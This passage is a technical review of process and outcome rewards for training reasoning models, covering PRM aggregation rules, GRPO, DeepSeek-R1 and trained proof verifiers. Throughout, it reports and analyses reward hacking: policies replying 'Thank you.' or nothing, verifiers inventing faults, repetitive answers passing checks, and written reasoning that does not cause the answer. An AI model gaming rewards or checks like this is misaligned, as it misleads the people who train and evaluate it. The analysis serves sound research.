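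R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants for a given reward model. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times larger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off. In their experiments, the large model's score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early would have done little for the Berkeley runs, where accuracy never rose much.

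### How the aggregation rule shapes the failure

How the Berkeley team combined step scores helps explain why the two runs failed differently. With the Qwen PRM, a solution's reward was its lowest step score, so adding a step could lower the reward but never raise it. A policy that gets nearly every AIME problem wrong will probably make an error if it keeps writing, so the safest choice is to stop after a sentence that can't be wrong.

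Multiplying the scores creates the same incentive. Averaging them doesn't help either, because a solution of one perfect sentence has a perfect average. None of these rules rewards finishing the problem.

With the Skywork PRM, only the last step's score counted, so earlier mistakes didn't lower the reward as long as the solution ended in a way the PRM scored highly. Since Skywork's score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, an empty opening sentence from such a weak policy should score low. That may be why this run produced long wrong solutions rather than very short ones.

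Adding up the step scores causes a different problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train several Qwen models. The PRM gives good steps positive scores and bad steps negative ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for each step is the sum of its own score and all later ones. They propose using the lowest of these scores instead, and giving no credit or blame to steps after the worst one.

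Suppose a solution starts with a sensible plan that scores 0.8, followed by an error that scores −0.6 and a plausible continuation that scores 0.5. Before any comparison with other solutions, the two rules assign credit as follows.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Error | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Continuation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

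The sum makes the plan more probable even though the solution fails. In the real runs, this taught the policy to write plans and never solve the problems. Training with the sum collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the 7-billion-parameter math model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

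With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and accuracy improved. But around update 270, reward rose sharply while accuracy fell. The policy had started to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring each step without access to what comes after it, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow. The Berkeley Qwen run failed in nearly the same way, with a different PRM and a smaller policy.

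One of the first experiments with this kind of training had already shown that results depend heavily on how the step scores are combined. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with a small PRM, using the average, product, maximum or minimum of the step scores. On GSM8K, the maximum worked best, raising accuracy by a third over the starting policy, while the average and minimum made the policy worse. On MATH, every version of the PRM lowered accuracy, while a reward model that scored the whole solution once raised it by about 18%.

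The maximum did surprisingly well, given that it lets one good step make up for any number of bad ones. But the ranking of the rules may not carry over to stronger models, because the PRM had only 300 million parameters and the policy was very weak. A policy trained on either dataset alone got fewer than 3% of answers right on both tests.

### How far the Berkeley result reaches

A 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve almost no AIME problems, so there was little correct reasoning for any reward to reinforce, and few developers would set up training this way. The runs therefore can't show that training on step scores always fails. They are still evidence that these two PRMs judge reasoning poorly, because an accurate scorer would have given nearly all of the policy's output low scores, and the reward would have stayed low.

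Policy size probably matters less than problem difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model to about the same degree. Cheng and colleagues trained on about 8,000 MATH problems of medium to high difficulty, which their models could often solve. With step scores alone, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved from 33.5% to 40.3% on average, and their 7-billion-parameter math model improved from 39.5% to 49.3%. These figures come from the best version saved during training. Someone who kept training without checking answers would have ended up with a much worse model.

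The Berkeley runs also gave no reward for a correct final answer. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained its R1 model with rule-based rewards and no PRM, but a developer can also combine the two kinds of reward.

### Combining step scores with answer checks

Cheng and colleagues tried this by using step scores with the minimum rule on all their problems and adding answer checks for a random tenth of them, about 800. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

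| Policy | Before training | Answer checks on all problems | Step scores only | Step scores and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The mixed reward did best with all three policies. For the math-specialised 7-billion-parameter policy, though, almost all of the lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the policy solved 33 of 40 problems with the mixed reward and 24 with each of the other two. Without AMC23, this policy's averages under the three rewards are within a point of each other. With the other two policies, the mixed reward still leads by at least two points on the remaining benchmarks.

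Training stability is probably a better argument for mixing than these averages. With the minimum rule, the mixed run was about as stable as the one that used only answer checks, and the model didn't end up giving empty replies. On problems with answer checks, an empty reply misses the reward for a correct answer.

A mixed reward can still fail. When the team doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed at update 365, and the collapse took only five updates. The policy had begun to write long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, so the answer check accepted them. The PRM didn't catch the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

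Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, check every answer and use step scores as a secondary signal. Their method, PROGRS, uses a version of the Berkeley team's Qwen PRM, recalibrated to estimate the chance of success. For each problem, it averages the PRM scores of the solutions with wrong answers and subtracts that average from each of those scores. Solutions with right answers keep their full PRM score in addition to the reward for the answer.

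In one example, the task is to maximise an expression in four positive variables. The policy assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, while the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution reads well, and the PRM gives it 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of wrong solutions to this problem, reduces its bonus to 0.093. A wrong solution can still get a bonus by scoring above that average, but the bonuses for all the wrong solutions average zero.

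A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500. Training on answer checks alone reached 68.4% with the same number of samples and 69.7% with twice as many. Without the subtraction, PROGRS's accuracy fell to 67.8%, so adding the raw step scores was slightly worse than leaving them out. The policy also tended to write longer solutions on harder problems.

Subtracting only from wrong solutions widens the gap between right and wrong answers, which acts like a larger reward for correct answers. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction only makes the updates less noisy and leaves their average unchanged, but that would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every solution. Their results suggest that the difference matters. With four samples per problem, subtracting one average from all solutions gave 63.8% on MATH-500, while PROGRS got 74.1%.

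The advantage is less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS led on three of six benchmarks and trailed on AMC 2023, 57% to 66%. The comparisons also leave out the extra compute needed to run the PRM during training, and the benchmarks check only final answers.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also favours a mixture, but the evidence is thin because it comes from single training runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 45 test problems.

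The best mixture may also change during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trains video-editing agents with one reward for the finished task and another for how well the agent works at each turn. When the weight on the per-turn reward was fixed, that reward kept rising after update 30 while the task reward fell, possibly because the agents spent too many of their limited turns inspecting and reflecting. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. Nobody appears to have tried this schedule in the mathematical runs described here.

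## Rewarding only the final answer: DeepSeek-R1 and later tests

Combining step scores with answer checks can work, but the developer still needs a PRM that stays reliable as the policy changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used no learned scorers in its reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, skipping the usual supervised training on worked solutions, although the base model's general training text already included a lot of written reasoning. R1 went through further rounds of training to make its output more readable and more useful for general tasks.

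For a mathematics problem, R1-Zero had to write its reasoning and then give a final answer in a set format, such as inside a box. A program compared the answer with a reference and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to mark its reasoning and its answer as separate parts. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was valid.

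### Why DeepSeek avoided learned scorers

Guo and colleagues had observed that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, whether they score outcomes or steps. Retraining them also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. The team wanted to leave the reasoning unconstrained, too, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might keep a policy from finding better ones.

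DeepSeek's example of reward hacking comes from a reward model that scored helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards of this type only for the final 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning. That reward model didn't score mathematics, so the Berkeley runs are more direct evidence against training on step scores alone.

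Long reasoning also makes steps hard to define and judge. R1-Zero's solutions can run to thousands of tokens, and the policy often drops an approach or corrects itself partway. A developer would have to decide whether a sentence, an equation or a whole attempt counts as a step, and whether a mistake the policy later corrects counts as an error. Guo and colleagues raise a similar problem with value models, which predict success from a partial solution. This is hard when later text may revise or contradict that partial solution. The objection also applies to PRMs trained to predict whether continuations of a partial solution succeed, because they are value models too.

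DeepSeek did use a learned judge to help choose examples for R1's supervised training. For some problems, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared solutions with reference answers. Filtering examples once gives a policy much less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's errors than thousands of updates against the judge's scores would.

### How right and wrong answers become a training signal

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the dominant algorithm for training on automatic checks. GRPO builds on Proximal Policy Optimization, which usually trains a value model about as large as the policy and measures each output against that model's prediction. GRPO removes the value model and compares each solution with other solutions to the same problem.

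For each problem, the policy writes a group of G solutions (16 in DeepSeek's training). If their rewards are r_1, …, r_G, solution i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Let ρ_i be the probability of solution i under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The update maximises the group's average of

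min[ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β KL(π, π_ref).

The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so pushing a solution's probability past that range in the favoured direction brings no gain. The last term is the KL penalty from the previous section, with a reference policy π_ref in place of the starting policy. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β to just 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The policy could therefore move far from its starting point, which would be risky with a learned scorer.

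Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to n² + 9 = 6n, whose only answer is 3. All eight follow the required format, so the format reward cancels out.

| Number of solutions | Reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sound | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Wrong factorisation, rescued by a later check | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Sound, but the policy writes −3 in the box | −3 | 0 | −0.77 |
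| 4 | Nonsense | Other numbers | 0 | −0.77 |

The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. The advantage is (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29 for a right answer and (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77 for a wrong one.

The solution with the wrong factorisation gets the same credit as the two sound ones, and the solution that is sound until a slip at the end gets the same penalty as nonsense. Because every step in a solution shares one advantage, the update reinforces the factoring error and discourages the good steps before the slip.

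The size of the advantage depends on how many solutions are right. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65 and the others get −0.38. A lucky answer therefore gets its biggest boost on hard problems, which is also where Zheng and colleagues found the most flawed steps behind right answers.

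A model can also earn the reward by guessing. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time.

Checking a final answer also requires a reference answer to compare it with. A problem that asks for a proof already states its conclusion, so all the difficulty is in the argument. DeepSeek left proofs out of the training set because their correctness is hard to determine, and its later work on proofs uses a trained verifier instead of an answer check. Guo and colleagues cite writing as another task that lacks a reliable reward.

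### Do right answers bring sound reasoning?

Rewarding correct final answers has produced large gains in accuracy. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which it can't have memorised because the exam came out after its training.

A fixed rule is also harder to game than a learned scorer, because writing style doesn't affect whether two numbers match. But the gains depend on the starting model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while one of the same size trained on R1's solutions reached 72.6%.

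These figures count only final answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers also improves the reasoning, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let c be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, s and f the chances that sound and flawed reasoning end in the right answer, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group,

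average advantage of sound solutions = (1 − c)(s − f) / σ

average advantage of flawed solutions = −c(s − f) / σ.

If s is greater than f, training favours sound reasoning on average, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. In the group of eight, three solutions have sound reasoning, and two of them reach the right answer. The other five have flawed reasoning, and one of them reaches the right answer. The average advantage is +0.60 for the sound solutions and −0.36 for the flawed ones.

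The theorem treats all flawed solutions as one class, so it doesn't distinguish those that reach the right answer. A policy that often factors wrongly but always checks its candidates will nearly always get the right answer, and training will reinforce that habit along with the sound methods. Once every solution in a group reaches the right answer, the advantages are zero and training no longer pushes the policy to remove the remaining flaws. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce incorrect reasoning when it happens to produce right answers.

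They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with answer checks. Earlier work had used Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K solutions has the right answer, and found that models without this training catch up with trained ones as K grows. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. But when K is large, a model can also score well by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses include the right one about 64% of the time.

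Wen and colleagues therefore counted a success only if at least one of K solutions had both the right answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged each solution's reasoning several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model now stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024. The effect was less clear on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

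They also repeated the training and tracked its progress. The share of right answers with sound reasoning began to rise almost immediately and kept rising. After 180 steps, the policy got the right answer nearly every time on most of the easier training problems, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed reasoning. This fits the advantage formula, which gives no signal when every answer in a group is right.

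This is the best evidence here that outcome rewards improve the validity of the steps, but it relies on a small judge. Hard2Verify showed that small verifiers often accept flawed steps, and this one may also favour the trained model's style. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The AIME gap remained when a solution had to pass every one of the judge's checks, but that requirement doesn't remove errors the judge makes every time.

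### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Even if the written steps are valid, the model may not have used them to reach its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure whether the steps affect the answer and whether another model can recover the answer from those steps.

The first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts off the reasoning early and makes the model answer at once. If the full reasoning has T tokens and p_k is the probability that the model assigns to its final answer after seeing only the first k, then

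CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)],

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.1 for the first 60% of the reasoning and 0.9 from then on. Using base-2 logarithms, CIR is 0.32. If the probability starts at 0.88 and ends at 0.90, CIR is below 0.001, because the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

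The second measure is sufficiency of reasoning (SR). The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o-mini to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without. A solution scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. A low score indicates that the reasoning leaves out information the reader needs.

Yu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards based on answer checks. The 40 tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection that includes algebra, geometry, word sorting and logic puzzles. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1.

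To test whether the reasoning helped, they also trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model that wrote out its reasoning was about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. In an extreme case, the Llama model's entire reasoning on a number puzzle was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

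CIR and SR did reliably increase on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. They also increased on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The decline therefore seems to affect mainly tasks that a model can learn without writing out its reasoning, so it is less of a concern for long proofs. But even on MATH, the verifier still gave different answers with and without the question in 58% of cases.

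Neither measure tests whether the steps are true. A false step can raise CIR if it determines the answer. It can also give an SR of 1 if it leads GPT-4o-mini to the same wrong answer both times.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, they trained the model before reinforcement learning to imitate a few worked solutions from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65 by the end of reinforcement learning, and accuracy also improved. The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the answer reward, which raised both measures and left final accuracy about the same.

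Adding SR to the reward puts a learned model back into training, so a policy might learn to game it, for example by copying the question into its reasoning. The researchers tested for this by deleting restatements of the question before measuring SR, and the gains remained. This rules out copying the question as the explanation, but a policy might find other shortcuts with longer training.

### Step rewards without a learned scorer

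*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, from July 2026, avoids a learned scorer by comparing the policy's calculations with those in a reference solution. The process reward is the share of steps that match, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The paper trains Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K's grade-school problems with this reward alone, an answer check alone, and three mixtures of the two. It measures accuracy on 1,319 test problems and reasoning quality on just 45.

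| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Average difference from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

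The policy trained only on steps was the most accurate, but its reasoning was the least often valid. GPT-4o, as judge, frequently found contradictions and structural inconsistencies in its solutions. A reward for each matching calculation doesn't require the calculations to form a consistent solution, and the policy's longer solutions left more room for contradictions. The paper's abstract says step-only training led to higher step validity, but the paper's results contradict this.

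The accuracy advantage may be largely due to the weak policy. Training used groups of five solutions, and if a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 59% of such groups contain no right answer, so checking answers provides no signal. Partial credit for matching steps can still separate those solutions. A stronger policy would have more groups with both right and wrong answers and would need partial credit less.

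*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) reports the opposite result with Qwen3-4B on the same dataset. A right-or-wrong reward with a small bonus for format gave 40% accuracy. A reward that combined closeness to the right number with measures such as fluency and the use of step words gave 28%, and two schedules that shifted between the rewards each gave 33%. Sahoo notes that a policy can raise its score on some of these measures without reasoning better, for instance by inserting words like "first" and "second" with no real logic behind them. This evidence is also weak, since it comes from one short run per reward and a test of 100 problems.

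The two step-level rewards measure different things, which may explain the disagreement. Matching a reference calculation is close to checking the mathematics, while counting step words only measures how the solution looks. Reference matching also suits grade-school arithmetic better than harder problems. A 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K will mostly use the same few calculations as the reference, but a strong model on an olympiad problem may find a different valid method and get little or no credit.

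## Verifiers trained to judge proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2 and its successors

Another approach extends reinforcement learning to the proof problems that DeepSeek left out of R1's training. It trains a generative verifier on expert-graded proofs, then uses the verifier's grades as the reward for a model that writes proofs. But this brings back a learned scorer, which the proof-writing model may learn to exploit.

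*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still write many invalid proofs and often judge them valid, even when the flaws are obvious. DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier to judge proofs before it trained a model to write them.

### The verifier and the meta-verifier

The team collected 17,503 proof problems from contest collections on Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for competition mathematics. Another DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors. Experts then graded a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. Published solutions couldn't replace this work because, as *ProofVerifier* (2026) points out,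 they supply valid proofs but not the invalid ones a verifier also has to learn from.

The verifier reads the problem, the proof and the grading rules, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a grade s′. If the expert's grade is s, the reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise.

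This reward depends on the grade, not the analysis. Suppose a proof omits an essential case and an expert grades it 0. A verifier response that points out the missing case and gives 0 earns the full reward, but so does one that objects to a valid line of algebra and gives 0. A verifier can therefore do well on bad proofs by inventing faults.

To close this gap, experts graded the verifier's analyses on the same three-level scale, according to whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade. The team trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades and multiplied its output into the verifier's reward:

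R_V = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

In the example, the response that found the missing case still earns 1, and the one that invented a fault earns 0 if the meta-verifier detects that the fault is invented. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average score for the quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores, so some of the gain could be reward hacking.

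### Rewarding the writer for judging itself

The writer starts as a copy of the trained verifier, and Shao and colleagues train it with GRPO, the group-based algorithm used for R1. The simplest reward would be the verifier's grade for each proof. But when they prompted the writer to produce a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws.

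They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. Each response contains a proof, an analysis of that proof and the writer's own grade s′. If the verifier grades the proof s, the writer earns

R = R_format × [0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta],

where R_meta is now the meta-verifier's grade for the self-analysis. The table assumes that the format is correct and R_meta is 1.

| Verifier's grade | Writer's own grade | Reward |
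|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that correctly marks its own failed proof as a failure gets a reward of 0.24 instead of 0. It gets a much higher reward if it repairs the proof before submitting it, which is what the team wanted.

The self-assessment doesn't have to be well calibrated. Suppose the verifier has a 60% chance of giving a proof a 1 and a 40% chance of giving it a 0. Claiming a 1 earns 0.60 on average, while claiming a 0 earns 0.55. The best strategy is to claim a 1 whenever the proof is more likely than not to get one.

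A more serious weakness is that s is the verifier's grade, which may be wrong. If the writer reports a fatal error that the verifier missed, its reward falls from 1.00 to 0.76. Training on this reward therefore teaches the writer to agree with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong.

### New labels as the writer improves

As the model that writes proofs improves, its mistakes become subtler, so the verifier needs new graded proofs to learn to catch them. Experts take longer to grade these proofs, and the team gradually automated the grading. The verifier analyses each new proof n times. When an analysis reports faults, the meta-verifier reviews it m times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the reviews confirm it.

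The proof gets the lowest grade that any analysis gave it, if at least k valid analyses gave that grade. If no analysis reports a genuine fault, the proof gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figure.

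Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and the procedure relies on this. Running more analyses also raises the chance that at least one will find a given flaw. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the meta-verifier has nothing to review, and the proof enters the training data labelled as perfect. The next verifier then learns to accept such proofs, so automatic labelling can reinforce a verifier's errors on flaws it never catches, even if it improves the verifier on flaws it sometimes catches.

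### Competition results and who graded them

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote and checked its own proofs. It started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It then used the results to revise the best proofs, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

With this method, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and got partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Unnamed mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs, and the paper doesn't mention official contest graders. All three contests took place before DeepSeek released the model, so its training text may have included solutions.

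Even so, the expert grades are good evidence that the proof-writing model had learned more than how to satisfy its verifier. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it usually identified real faults in its own work.

The paper's other comparisons are weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category of a 91-problem in-house test, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained against it. The paper also used this verifier to measure how much repeated revision helped on IMO shortlist problems.

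### The arithmetic of pessimistic verification

Under the any-objection rule from the Hard2Verify experiments, a proof passes only if every check accepts it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) named this rule pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. If each check accepts a flawed proof 50% of the time and a sound one 95% of the time, and the checks make independent errors, a flawed proof passes eight checks with probability 0.50⁸, or 0.4%, and a sound one with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%.

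Extra checks help much less if they share a blind spot. Suppose the verifier never catches the errors in half of all flawed proofs and always catches those in the other half. Eight checks then accept 50% of flawed proofs, the same as one check. In a milder case, the verifier never catches the flaw in 10% of flawed proofs and misses the flaws in the rest 44% of the time on each check. The last column assumes that half of all the proofs are sound.

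| Checks | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| Eight, independent | 0.4% | 66% | 99% |
| Eight, blind to a tenth of flawed proofs | 10% | 66% | 87% |
| Eight, blind to half of flawed proofs | 50% | 66% | 57% |

In the last row, eight checks do worse than one because they reject more sound proofs without catching any more flawed ones. Using this rule as a training reward would be even worse, because training would favour proofs with flaws the verifier can't detect. Those proofs would always earn the reward, while sound proofs would earn it only 66% of the time.

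Huang and colleagues tested a version that checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on 300 olympiad solutions, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from about 68% to 84%, but the share of correct ones accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

They then examined proofs that the benchmark labelled correct but their method rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, they judged that nine were based on critical errors the benchmark's graders had missed, nine were based on minor errors, and two made no sense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 made no sense. Under pessimistic verification, a single fault invented by a weak verifier is enough to reject a sound proof, so it is more important to check the verifier's reasons.

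### Three open systems from 2026

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a proof writer with only 4 billion parameters. *AdvancedMathBench* trained a verifier to grade its benchmark of undergraduate and doctoral-exam proofs, but did not use it to train a proof writer. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model.

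| System | Source of the reward | Safeguards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| QED-Nano (April) | gpt-oss-20b grades each proof from 0 to 7 | A separate rubric for each problem; a manual review after training | 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench, or 56.9% with repeated attempts |
| *AdvancedMathBench* verifier (July) | gpt-oss-120b compares the verifier's analysis with an expert's | Reward for correct reasons; all eight checks must accept | Rough F1 of 82.1 |
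| Nemotron recipe (September) | A verifier's grade, as in DeepSeekMath-V2 but without the self-assessment term | All 16 checks from two versions of the model must accept | 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO |

The *AdvancedMathBench* meta-verifier has an easier task than DeepSeek's because its input includes an expert's analysis of the same proof. Its judgments matched the experts' 96.7% of the time. The team tested the verifier on 94 held-out proofs after each change. Rough F1 is balanced F1 calculated from the verdicts, without checking the stated reasons.

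| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rough F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| All eight checks must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the verifier for correct reasons improved its verdicts slightly. This is better evidence for meta-verification than DeepSeek's quality score, because the improvement was measured against expert labels. The largest gain came from adding about 1,200 sound proofs to the training data. The extra expert labels had mostly covered flawed proofs, which made the verifier too strict. To restore the balance, the team had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and kept the repairs that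 DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 judged valid. Any flaw that both models missed would enter the training data in a proof labeled sound.

The last row shows that the eight checks were far from independent. A single check accepted 23% of flawed proofs and 81.4% of sound ones. If the checks had been independent, almost no flawed proofs and only 19% of sound ones (0.814⁸) would have passed all eight, but 15% of flawed proofs and 79.4% of sound ones did. Repeated runs of one verifier mostly agree, so requiring all eight to accept a proof rejects few additional sound proofs but still misses many flawed ones.

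On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 got a Rough F1 of 70.6. The trained verifier had the advantage of learning from the same team's expert labels and may have seen other proofs of the same problems, so it is unclear how large its lead would be on new problems.

QED-Nano's judge grades each proof against a rubric for that problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics for about 5,000 olympiad problems, specifying which intermediate results earn points, which gaps lose points and which claims earn nothing. On 438 solutions graded by people, the judge was off by an average of 1.2 points after the team adjusted for each problem's average grade. They did this because equal leniency toward every solution to a problem cancels out in GRPO, but leniency toward one type of flaw still raises the reward for solutions with that flaw.

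Before reinforcement learning, Qu and colleagues trained the model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. The table shows the effect of each stage. Gemini 3 Pro graded the responses on the two proof benchmarks.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

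Reinforcement learning barely improved scores on IMO-ProofBench. It improved them much more on ProofBench, but the training prompt was based on that benchmark's grading prompt, so some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to one style of grading. Accuracy also rose by ten points on IMO-AnswerBench, where solutions have final answers, so the training improved more than the style of the proofs.

The Nemotron system has the strongest external result. It officially took part in the 2026 IMO, and the contest's graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Moshkov and colleagues used three versions of the model: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning, and one trained to imitate about 415,000 examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including proofs, revisions and checks. All three wrote proofs, and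 the two specialised versions checked each proof eight times.

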